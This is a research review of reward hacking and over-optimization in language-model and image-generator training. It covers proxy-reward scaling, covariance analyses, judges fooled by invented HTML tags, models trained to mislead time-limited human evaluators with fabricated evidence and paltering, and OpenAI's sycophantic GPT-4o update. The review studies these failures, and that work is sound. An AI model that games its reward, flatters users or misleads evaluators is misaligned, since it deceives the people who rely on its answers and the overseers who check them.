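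Their experiment follows the 2022 design with larger models. An open reward model with 70 billion weights supplied both the labels and the true reward. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion weights and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, a small chatbot wrote 8,192 answers, and each proxy selected the answer it scored highest among n of them. The researchers varied n and recorded the highest true reward each proxy reached.

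For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The √(log M) line also fitted well for the larger proxies, and when the researchers replaced best-of-n with the exponential reweighting that KL-penalized training aims for. Adding noise that flipped about a third of the labels lowered the variation explained to about 95% or 96%.

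A straight line in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and did slightly better for the smallest proxy when labels were noisy. The two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so the data for that proxy can't distinguish them. With clean labels and larger proxies, the square root fit significantly better. The choice makes little practical difference, since going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would add 30% of the earlier improvement under the square root and 37% under log M.

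The experiment supports the shape of the curve better than it supports the reasoning behind it. In the theory, the policy gains only from answers that appear in the comparisons, but every prompt and answer in the experiment was new, so the proxies gained entirely by generalizing from similar text. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of such generalization, but nobody has measured it. They also added comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The number of prompts may therefore matter as much as the number of labels.

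Above all, the "true" reward in these experiments is itself a reward model. It has its own biases toward length or confidence, and its errors count as correct. The results show how much a small model loses when it imitates a large one. The large model's departure from human judgment is an additional error, which more of its labels would not reduce. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences and with actual policy training as future work.

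### A covariance that decides between gain and loss

The ceiling gives the most that a policy could gain. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive what it does gain if training reaches the optimum. The optimal policy again multiplies each answer's probability by w = exp(r/λ)/Z, with the proxy reward as r. The average true reward after training is therefore the starting policy's average of w times the true reward. Because w averages 1, subtracting the old average leaves a covariance:

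change in true reward = Cov(true reward, w)

The covariance is computed over the starting policy's answers. Training helps if the answers it favors most are better than average and hurts if they are worse.

The ibuprofen question can illustrate this with three kinds of answer. Vague answers make up 90% of the starting policy's output and have a proxy reward and a true reward of 0. Careful answers make up 9% and have a reward of 2 on both. The last 1% are wrong but sound authoritative, with a proxy reward of 4 and a true reward of −2. When two sampled answers are of different kinds, the proxy gives the better one a higher reward 89% of the time.

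| Penalty λ | Vague | Careful | Wrong | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 43% | 32% | 26% | 1.66 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 14% | 84% | 3.62 | −1.40 |

The reward model is the same in every row. With a strong penalty, the weights grow moderately, and the many careful answers outweigh the few wrong ones. As λ shrinks, the answers with the highest proxy reward get most of the weight, and the covariance turns negative.

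The paper also compares this policy with one trained on the true reward. The difference depends on exp(e/λ), where e is the amount by which the proxy overrates an answer. Overrating an answer by one point multiplies its weight by 2.7 at λ = 1 and by about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. If all answers are overrated equally, the factor cancels. The effect on the weights grows exponentially with the error and with 1/λ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the loss does too, but the loss has a limit whenever the true reward does. In the table, the average can never fall below −2.

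Developers could use the identity to compare reward models before training anything, because it requires only samples from the starting policy and a trusted score for each sample. About 1,000 answers per prompt were usually enough for a stable estimate, but a sample of that size will miss rare exploits. If one answer in a million had a proxy reward of 10, the optimal policy at λ = 0.5 would give it over 93% of the probability, and 1,000 samples would almost certainly not contain it.

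When rewards are normally distributed, the best possible gain in the reward being optimized is σ√(2·KL), which agrees with the effort limit of Aouad and colleagues. Tests on summaries and on safety prompts found best-of-n close to the optimum at every KL, while PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimization fell well short. Real training runs may therefore gain less reward than the formulas allow for the same KL. These tests measured only the reward that the methods were optimizing, so this paper proves its prediction about overrated answers but does not test it.

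*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes tends to produce a catastrophe, even though simple or random behavior would be safe. Under the same conditions, limiting capability by the right amount gives valuable results, much as λ = 2 beats both no training and harder training in the table. A proof cannot establish whether real tasks meet those conditions.

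### A judge that knew the answers

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A simple rule can check the final answer to each problem, so the true reward doesn't depend on another model's output. In some runs, the training reward came from that rule, with a bonus for correct formatting. In others, it came from an LLM judge with 1.5 billion weights, which was given the right answer in its prompt and graded each solution from 1 to 5 for correctness.

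Without any safeguard, the judge's scores went sharply up, while accuracy on test problems peaked early and then fell. The policy had started to write superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, which confused the judge into giving high grades. The table shows test accuracy after training:

| Safeguard | 0.5B policy, rule | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, rule | 1.5B policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
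| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The algorithm was the same with both kinds of reward, so the comparison isolates the harm done by the surrogate. The surrogate lowered the smaller policy's score by 31 points. The larger policy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, far worse than it would have done with no training. Training used only the judge's scores, without backpropagating through the judge, so a surrogate can do this much damage without supplying a gradient.

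*Gradient regularization* acts on the policy's own gradient. Instead of the expected reward J alone, training maximizes

J(θ) − γ · ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where θ stands for the policy's weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large where a small change in the weights would change the reward a lot. The idea is that an exploit is often a narrow peak. A particular string of brackets fools the judge, and a slightly different one does not, whereas a correct solution stays correct if the wording changes a little. In the unprotected run, the gradient did grow just as the exploitation began.

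To compute the penalty's effect, the algorithm takes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny step along it, takes the gradient again on the same answers, and uses the difference between the two gradients. In one set of math experiments, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. The added time was small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

The regularizer helped in other settings too. On general chatbot prompts, with a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences, a 3-billion-parameter policy beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with the regularizer, 52.8% with a KL penalty, and 44.2% with no safeguard. GPT-4.1 Nano also judged those comparisons.

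Only part of the regularizer's benefit comes from preventing exploits. Accuracy also rose by 3 to 4 points with the rule-based reward, which checks the final answer exactly, partly because the policy optimized less for the easy formatting bonus. On a harder set of math problems, unregularized training kept improving on the easiest questions after the first 250 steps but got slightly worse on the hardest, and the regularizer prevented that decline.

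Even with the regularizer, policies trained with the judge scored 8 to 15 points below those trained with the rule. The theory behind the regularizer also assumes outputs that vary continuously and covers only sharp errors. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method may favor answers that are wrong over a broad, flat region. A mistake that most raters share could create such a region. If a reassuring tone earns a high score in any wording, for example, the error produces no narrow peak. The policies and the judge were also very small, and brackets should mislead a stronger judge less often.

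### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

All the arguments so far treat an error as a cost. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that this is not always right, because training has to get from the starting policy to a better one and some errors clear the way. In a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer, that number grows at the rate

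π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability. A common answer that is slightly above average can therefore grow faster than a rare one that is excellent.

An error in the reward model can help a policy reach the best answer sooner. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has 0.8 and 20%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, and the mediocre answer grows about 17 times as fast as the best one. Once the policy gives almost nothing but the mediocre answer, the average is close to 0.8, the best answer is rare and only slightly above average, and progress nearly stops. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer is above average, and the policy moves straight toward it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by this error can be arbitrarily long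 if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

| Reward error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful, because the policy may settle on it |
| A bad answer scores in the middle and is more likely at the start than the best one | Harmful, because the policy can stall on it |
| A score is wrong but below the policy's starting average | Usually harmless, unless the answer is the best one |
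| A score is wrong for an answer the policy almost never gives | Harmless at first |
| A likely, mediocre answer scores too low | Can be helpful |

The fourth row's guarantee for rare answers covers only a fixed length of training, and the longer the training, the exponentially rarer an answer has to be for the guarantee to hold. An exploit that doesn't matter in a short run can therefore determine the outcome if training continues long enough. This is why the row doesn't contradict the ibuprofen table, where answers that began at 1% took over.

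Partial credit is a practical example. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes usually worked. There were exceptions, including one where partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed.

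If errors differ this much in their effects, counting them is a poor way to choose a reward model. The standard measure is accuracy, the share of labeled comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and treated another reward model's scores as the true reward. They also tested a modified accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected answers score below the policy's average. The modified version usually predicted the improvement from training better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

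Other projects have found the same weakness. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that some reward models that predicted preferences well did much worse when a policy was trained against them. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that a reward model with a higher score on a well-known accuracy benchmark did not necessarily produce a better chatbot, and that how easily the reward model could be exploited mattered more.

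Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a newer benchmark, is a good guide to how well a reward model will work in best-of-n sampling, but the paper calls high accuracy necessary and not sufficient for reinforcement learning. This difference makes sense because best-of-n chooses among the starting policy's own answers, while reinforcement learning can make very rare answers common. The paper advises developers against simply downloading the top-ranked reward model and suggests using that model's training recipe with their own policy and data.

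## Is following the surrogate's gradient worse than using only its score?

Using only a surrogate's scores can do serious damage, but many researchers think following its gradient adds to the risk. According to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey of methods for image generators, fine-tuning on a differentiable reward avoids the noise and inefficiency of reinforcement learning but introduces a risk of over-optimization. Image generation is a good place to test this claim because pixels vary smoothly and developers use both kinds of training.

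### Better aim, or just more speed?

A gradient might steer a policy directly toward the scorer's errors. Researchers make *adversarial images* by following a classifier's gradient to a change that no person would notice but that flips the classifier's answer. This works because an image contains so many numbers. Suppose a scorer responds equally strongly to each of the 786,432 numbers in a 512 by 512 image, positively to some and negatively to others. If every number moves by one brightness level in the direction the gradient indicates, all the effects add up. If each number moves up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is only about 887 (√786,432) times the effect of a single number. The gradient's change is therefore about 887 times as effective as a typical random change, and about 230 times as effective as the best of 10,000.

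Score-only training also needs noise in the policy, and this noise can make narrow exploits harder to find. The training raises the average reward over noisy versions of an output, and a narrow bump in the reward hardly affects that average. If a bell-shaped bump is half as wide as the noise, averaging leaves 45% of its height when the output is a single number, but only 0.03% when the output is ten numbers.

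The rival explanation is that following the gradient leads to the same policy as using only the score, but sooner. The score-function and pathwise estimators agree on average when both train the same noisy policy. In the example with 786,432 numbers, the score-function estimate needs about 786,000 samples before its error is as small as the gradient itself, but it then points toward the same invisible speckle. On this view, the harm depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, whichever method moved it.

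The two explanations predict different results for a gradient-trained policy and a score-trained policy that have moved the same distance from their starting point. If the gradient steers a policy into the surrogate's blind spots more effectively, people should like the gradient-trained policy's images less. If it only moves the policy faster, people should like both policies' images equally, and the gradient-trained policy would look worse after the same number of training steps only because it had moved further.

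### DRaFT

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, introduced DRaFT, short for Direct Reward Fine-Tuning. They used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator:

1. The generator makes an image from the prompt in 50 denoising steps, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.
2. A reward model scores the image.
3. The gradient runs back through the reward model, the decoder and the denoising steps to a small set of added weights. To save memory, the algorithm stores only the input to each step and recomputes the rest on the way back.
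4. The optimizer changes the added weights to raise the score. The generator's original weights stay frozen.

A variant called DRaFT-K sends the gradient through only the last K denoising steps and treats the half-finished image before them as a constant. This saves computing time and, to the researchers' surprise, also made each training step more effective. The table shows results for HPSv2, a reward model trained on people's choices between images:

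| Denoising steps the gradient passes through | Average HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.270 |
| 50 (all) | 0.303 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.347 |

Over many steps the gradient tends to explode, which makes training unstable. Using the gradient through only the last step (K = 1) works well in practice, although that gradient is nearly at right angles to the gradients through more than 30 steps and so almost unrelated to the slope of the whole process. Training this way still changes the entire image, because the added weights act in all 50 steps. Another variant adds noise to the finished image, repeats the last step and combines the gradients. It learned about twice as fast as K = 1 and reached 0.354.

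Clark and colleagues also compared DRaFT with DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that treats each denoising step as an action and uses only the final score. The prompts were the names of 45 common animals, and the reward was a network that rates an image's beauty from 1 to 10. DDPO needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4, and DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster.

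The gradient-trained images improved at first but later all looked very similar. Randomly switching off as much as 95% of the reward model during training (*dropout*) did not prevent this. Rewarding differences between images made them more varied, but also overly stylized and lower-scoring. Clark and colleagues concluded that such failures point to deficiencies in existing reward models.

Two of their other results fit the idea that training on a scorer's gradients exploits its blind spots. When they trained the generator so that a classifier would label its pictures of a mouse as a cat, it added cat-like textures but left the mouse's shape mostly unchanged. And a generator trained on PickScore, another preference model, raised the HPSv2 score by 0.018, about a quarter of the 0.077 gained by training on HPSv2 itself. Much of a gain can be specific to one scorer, though some of the difference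 may reflect the scorers' different tastes rather than error. Neither experiment included a generator trained using only scores, which might have shown the same effects.

### Does maximizing a reward always destroy variety?

In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) argue that collapse results from maximizing the expected reward, not from defects in the reward model. Korbak and colleagues had already shown for language models that, without a penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring output, because moving probability to that output from any lower-scoring one raises the average reward.

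The argument does not depend on the training algorithm, so DRaFT and DDPO would both collapse if they ran to the optimum. It also explains why dropout failed. Averaging the score over all the random ways of switching off parts of the network gives another fixed score, with its own highest-scoring image.

The lemma is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but its proof, though sound, shows only a loss of variety, which is different from exploiting a scorer's mistakes. Even a perfect scorer could lead to a single excellent image per prompt, because a reward that scores one image at a time can't measure variety across a set. The proof also assumes that the policy can take any form and that no penalty constrains it, and it describes the optimum, which a real training run may never reach.

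The scorer's defects still matter, because they affect which images the optimal policy produces and whether it has to produce only one. Suppose a person finds 1,000 pictures of a lighthouse equally good. If the scorer gave them all the same top score, any mixture of them would be optimal, and the policy would not have to collapse to a single picture. But a neural network almost never gives two images exactly the same score. If one picture scores 0.01 above the other 999, the optimal policy without a penalty produces only that picture, even though the person finds the others just as good.

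With a KL penalty, variety can survive if the penalty's weight, λ, is large enough relative to the gaps between scores. If the starting policy produces all 1,000 pictures equally often, the favored picture's share at the optimum is 0.3% with λ = 0.01 and 96% with λ = 0.001.

### The same failures without a gradient

*GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) trained a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with GRPO, which uses only the reward's value. The reward was GenEval, a rule-based check of properties such as the number and position of objects. The paper then scored the resulting images with HPSv3, a preference model not used in training, and measured diversity by the distances between embeddings of images generated from the same prompt.

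| Training | GenEval (the reward) | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Without a KL penalty, GRPO brought the training reward close to its maximum, while the preference score and diversity each fell by about 30%. The images were noisy, with blurred backgrounds. A reward for legible writing in images had a similar but smaller effect. Accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93, while HPSv3 fell to 8.11 and diversity to 18.15. The KL penalty prevented the damage shown in the table, but the policy trained with it received much less reward, so it may have optimized less.

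GARDO, the researchers' own method, is also score-only. It applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. It also updates the reference policy during training and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group. GARDO matched GRPO's GenEval score with far less damage, so two score-only policies can reach the same proxy reward with very different side effects. Part of GARDO's lead in diversity is expected because its training directly rewards distances between embeddings.

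*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) reports that under DDPO, which uses only the reward's score, pictures of "a dog washing dishes" became cartoonish and over-saturated as the reward rose. Jena and colleagues describe images from gradient-based training in much the same words. If both methods produce the same look, the rewards and the objective are more likely causes than the gradient.

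Studies of the KL penalty disagree about whether the harm depends only on how much a policy has optimized the reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the penalty mainly slows training, and that runs with and without it exploited the reward in similar ways when they reached comparable rewards. But *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that a score-only method produced fewer blank white backgrounds, and kept its high reward, with a penalty that adapts during training. Both findings rest largely on looking at sample images.

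The strict claim that only distance matters is probably wrong. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on text, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning gave different results at the same KL divergence, and neither used the reward model's gradient. So the optimization method also matters, and following the gradient could still be an especially bad one.

### The closest comparisons

Several experiments compare training on the surrogate's gradient with training on its score alone. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise the beauty score of its images. With DRaFT and ReFL, which both use the gradient, the score rose high while diversity and agreement with the prompt fell sharply. DDPO, which uses only the score, never reached a comparable beauty score, so we can't tell from its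 images how much damage a score-only method would have done at that level.

Their own method also follows the reward's gradient, but adds a KL penalty. It takes one noisy denoising step, uses a second network to predict the finished image from the result, and sends the gradient back through that single step. It achieved high rewards while keeping the images diverse, so following the gradient does not always cause collapse.

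Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, come closest to a controlled test. To speed up image generation, they trained students that use 8 or 5 denoising steps to match a teacher that uses 256 or 50. Each student started with the teacher's weights, and its reward was the similarity between its image and the teacher's image from the same starting noise. They trained some students with PPO and others by backpropagating from the reward, keeping the starting weights, the prompts and the number of passes through the prompts the same.

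The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better, and the ranges are standard deviations across runs.

| Images and reward | Before training | PPO | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one similarity measure | 35.0 | 18.8 ± 2.0 | 21.7 ± 1.3 |
| ImageNet, four measures | 35.0 | 18.6 ± 1.6 | 19.8 ± 0.2 |
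| COCO, one measure | 31.5 | 27.4 ± 0.8 | 31.8 ± 0.2 |
| COCO, four measures | 31.5 | 26.4 ± 0.8 | 29.6 ± 0.6 |

PPO had the better average in all four cases, clearly on COCO and less clearly on ImageNet. Tighkhorshid and colleagues offer the blind-spot hypothesis, which includes the smoothing effect of PPO's noise, as one explanation.

As they acknowledge, however, the comparison measures several differences at once. The backpropagation runs used a denoising process without noise, and to fit in memory they sent the gradient through only some of the steps, so the earliest steps received no gradient. This handicaps a student that has to compensate for its larger steps throughout denoising, and Neupane and colleagues argue that early steps influence the final image most.

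In the third row, backpropagation left the FID nearly unchanged. The student may have overshot a good solution or learned little from the truncated gradient. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations because it covers only image quality and variety, not how much reward each student earned or how far it moved. However, Tighkhorshid and colleagues report that PPO outperformed every baseline at every point they checked, which counts against overshooting if those baselines included backpropagation.

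PPO was not safe either. When training continued past the planned length, the reward stayed high or kept rising while the images developed artifacts.

### A sparing use of gradients in text

Some evidence from text points the other way. In Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, the reward model's gradient steers a language model while it writes, and the language model's weights do not change. Their method, GGRO, has four steps:

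1. The model writes normally until it is unsure of the next token, as measured by entropy.
2. The reward model's gradient estimates how each possible token would change the reward, and the algorithm inserts the most promising one.
3. The model continues from there until it is unsure again.
4. The algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 a few times for the same segment and keeps the version with the highest exact score.

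Lin and Zhang compared GGRO with best-of-n sampling on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. As n rose from 2 to 48, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while its reward kept climbing. GGRO's accuracy rose steadily as the number of repeats went from 1 to 8, and its reward leveled off. Lin and Zhang conclude that GGRO resists reward hacking better than best-of-n does.

But the gradient isn't the only difference between GGRO and best-of-n. GGRO picks among at most eight versions of a short segment, while best-of-n picks among up to 48 whole answers and so has more chances to find one that the reward model overrates. Lin and Zhang give the smaller search as a reason for GGRO's robustness. GGRO may also have optimized less, since its reward leveled off, as expected under the rival hypothesis.

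A fairer control keeps the procedure the same but replaces the gradient's tokens with ordinary samples. Lin and Zhang ran this control at one setting. Its accuracy was 52.9%, compared with 54.0% for GGRO, whose results varied by about 0.7 points between runs. The gradient mattered more on a test of harmful requests, where it cut the share that got a harmful answer from 38% to 26%. So the gradient is useful, but Lin and Zhang did not test whether the control's accuracy also falls with more search. The control might be just as robust as GGRO because it has few candidates.

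Relying more heavily on the gradient gave worse results. The same experiments included SEA, which uses the reward model's gradient to adjust the probabilities of a whole answer. An LLM judge rated its answers 7.34 for helpfulness, compared with 8.03 for the untouched model and 8.75 for GGRO, and Lin and Zhang found that its text was often incoherent. Tejaswi and colleagues had also found that too many gradient updates per step hurt quality. GGRO uses the gradient only to propose a token. The language model then writes the rest of the segment, and GGRO uses the exact score to decide whether to keep it, which probably limits the harm from a misleading gradient.

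### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to train gradient-based and score-only policies against the same surrogate, compare them at the same KL divergence, and have new human raters judge which outputs are better. Tighkhorshid and colleagues held the surrogate fixed but did not match the KL divergence or use human raters. GRADE's comparison for text also lacked matched KL divergence and human raters, and its score-only policy had hardly changed during training.

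Jena and colleagues had 36 participants vote on sets of nine images, collecting more than 1,500 votes. Participants found DRaFT's images less varied and of lower quality than those from a method that uses the original model for the early denoising steps and the DRaFT-trained model for the later ones. People can clearly see the loss of variety, but both sets of images came from gradient-based training, so the study doesn't compare following the gradient with using only the score.

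Researchers usually evaluate results with other reward models instead of human judges. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) used this practice to measure overoptimization, training on one reward model and checking whether the scores from others also rose. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) does the same with recent generators, training on one preference model and testing on 400 new prompts with several others. The four rival training methods in its main comparison all use reward gradients.

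A second scorer catches exploits that work only on the first, but it can miss those that work on both. HPSv2 and PickScore, for example, are fine-tuned versions of the same image-and-text network. Following one scorer's gradient could exploit a flaw inherited from that network and raise both scores.

Matching the KL divergence is also harder for images than for text. If each denoising step adds normal noise with standard deviation σ, that step contributes

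‖μ − μ₀‖² / (2σ²)

to the KL divergence of the whole denoising process, where μ and μ₀ are the average outputs of the trained and original models. Halving the noise quadruples the divergence for the same change in the image. DRaFT's usual sampler adds no noise after the start, so σ is zero and the formula gives infinity for any change at all. When Clark and colleagues tried a KL penalty, they used the squared difference between the two models' noise predictions at the last step instead. A matched comparison would need both methods to use the same noisy sampler, and the method of Kang and colleagues shows that gradient-based training can work with one.

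## Are raters, tests and real outcomes safer when used directly?

Asking new human raters to decide which training method does more harm assumes that people judge outputs well. Blaming a surrogate for a bad result rests on a similar assumption, that the raters, tests or outcomes behind it would have given a better one. If all the scores are on the same scale,

true quality − surrogate's score = (true quality − signal) + (signal − surrogate's score)

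where the signal is the rating, test result or outcome that the surrogate imitates. The second bracket is the error that distillation adds. Training on the signal itself removes that error but leaves the first bracket, which is everything the signal fails to measure. A policy can exploit that gap too.

### Raters who approve of wrong answers

A rater's approval measures whether an answer looks right in the time available. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training widens the gap between looking right and being right. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage but only three minutes, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read all 5,000 tokens. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide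 whether it was correct.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for such arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

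Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the first reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not trying less hard. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote.

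The models learned from stand-ins for human approval, without the evaluators taking part in training, but their wrong answers still misled people. In the programming task, the stand-in was a simple rule rather than a learned model. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study had found that evaluators typically check a program with two or three simple tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with a person's verdict, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and 0.49 between actual correctness and a person's verdict. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

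However, the size of these effects is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they could not assess whether an answer was correct. The policy received only roughly the first 482 tokens of the passage, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question, so it could not learn to answer correctly.

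Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model, using a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or the programming task, in which about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short.

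The criticism limits the finding's scope, but people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. Those models had little chance of learning to give right ones. When models could learn the right answers, training on a preference model moved them toward those answers. The danger is greatest when a question is too hard for the policy and the evaluator has no time to check the answer.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later reported a similar pattern in a different setting. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading someone with true statements).

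Replacing raters with a reward model adds the biases described earlier, such as a preference for confident answers. It also removes the ability to check claims against outside sources. A rater who doubts that ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure medicine can look it up or call a pharmacist, while a reward model can only score the text. Raters lose this advantage if the developer allows them only three minutes per answer.

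### Rating advice after its consequences

A rating given at the end of a conversation is partly a prediction. The person has to guess whether the advice will work, and the model's own words shape the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried moving the rating to after the outcome. Their main setting is a shop in which a chatbot knows the features of three products and a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer's utility is

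U = 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement, and otherwise (lowest price of a suitable product) / (price paid)

If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,000 and a customer buys another 8K model for $1,250, the utility is 0.8. A customer who buys a 4K television because the chatbot called it 8K gets a utility of −1.

In training, a large language model played the customer, made the purchase decision and gave the feedback. For one chatbot it did so right after the conversation, and for the other after learning whether the product met the requirement. Then 200 people used the two chatbots in ten scenarios, half of them with each:

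| Feedback in training | Rating after the conversation (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Average utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

On average, people would have done better to buy nothing than to follow the first chatbot, yet their immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same. These ratings came directly from people, not from a surrogate, so the fault lies in when people were asked. A developer who had collected immediate ratings from live customers would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

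Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes are enough, even if the simulator makes mistakes. The simulator is not given the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort its predictions. That is correct, but the chatbot can still steer people toward choices that the simulator overrates. If the simulator treats ibuprofen as harmless with every blood pressure drug, advising people on these drugs to take it will always produce a good simulated outcome. In the shop this risk was small, because a table listed the true features of every product.

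With hindsight, people also learn only the consequences of what they did. Participants who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating, so if the chatbot had wrongly told them that no television had 8K resolution, they would not have found out. The method therefore corrects false promises better than false warnings, and could leave a chatbot too cautious. Giving the evaluator complete information, which Liang and colleagues also tried in simulation, would avoid this problem, but outside a simulation nobody knows how the option they didn't choose would have turned out.

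### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

User reactions in a live product fall somewhere between ratings and outcomes. The user had a real need and may have acted on the answer, but usually reacts before the consequences are known. In April 2025, OpenAI's use of such reactions contributed to a well-known failure, which the company describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of giving honest or sensible advice. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took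 about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings data. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

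Nobody had rated the answers that the model wrote during training, so a learned predictor probably turned the thumbs data into scores. Errors in that predictor may have made things worse, but they can't be the whole explanation, because direct feedback from users was also favorable. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of real users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it went with the users' feedback over the testers' concerns.

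### Why outcomes are hard to learn from

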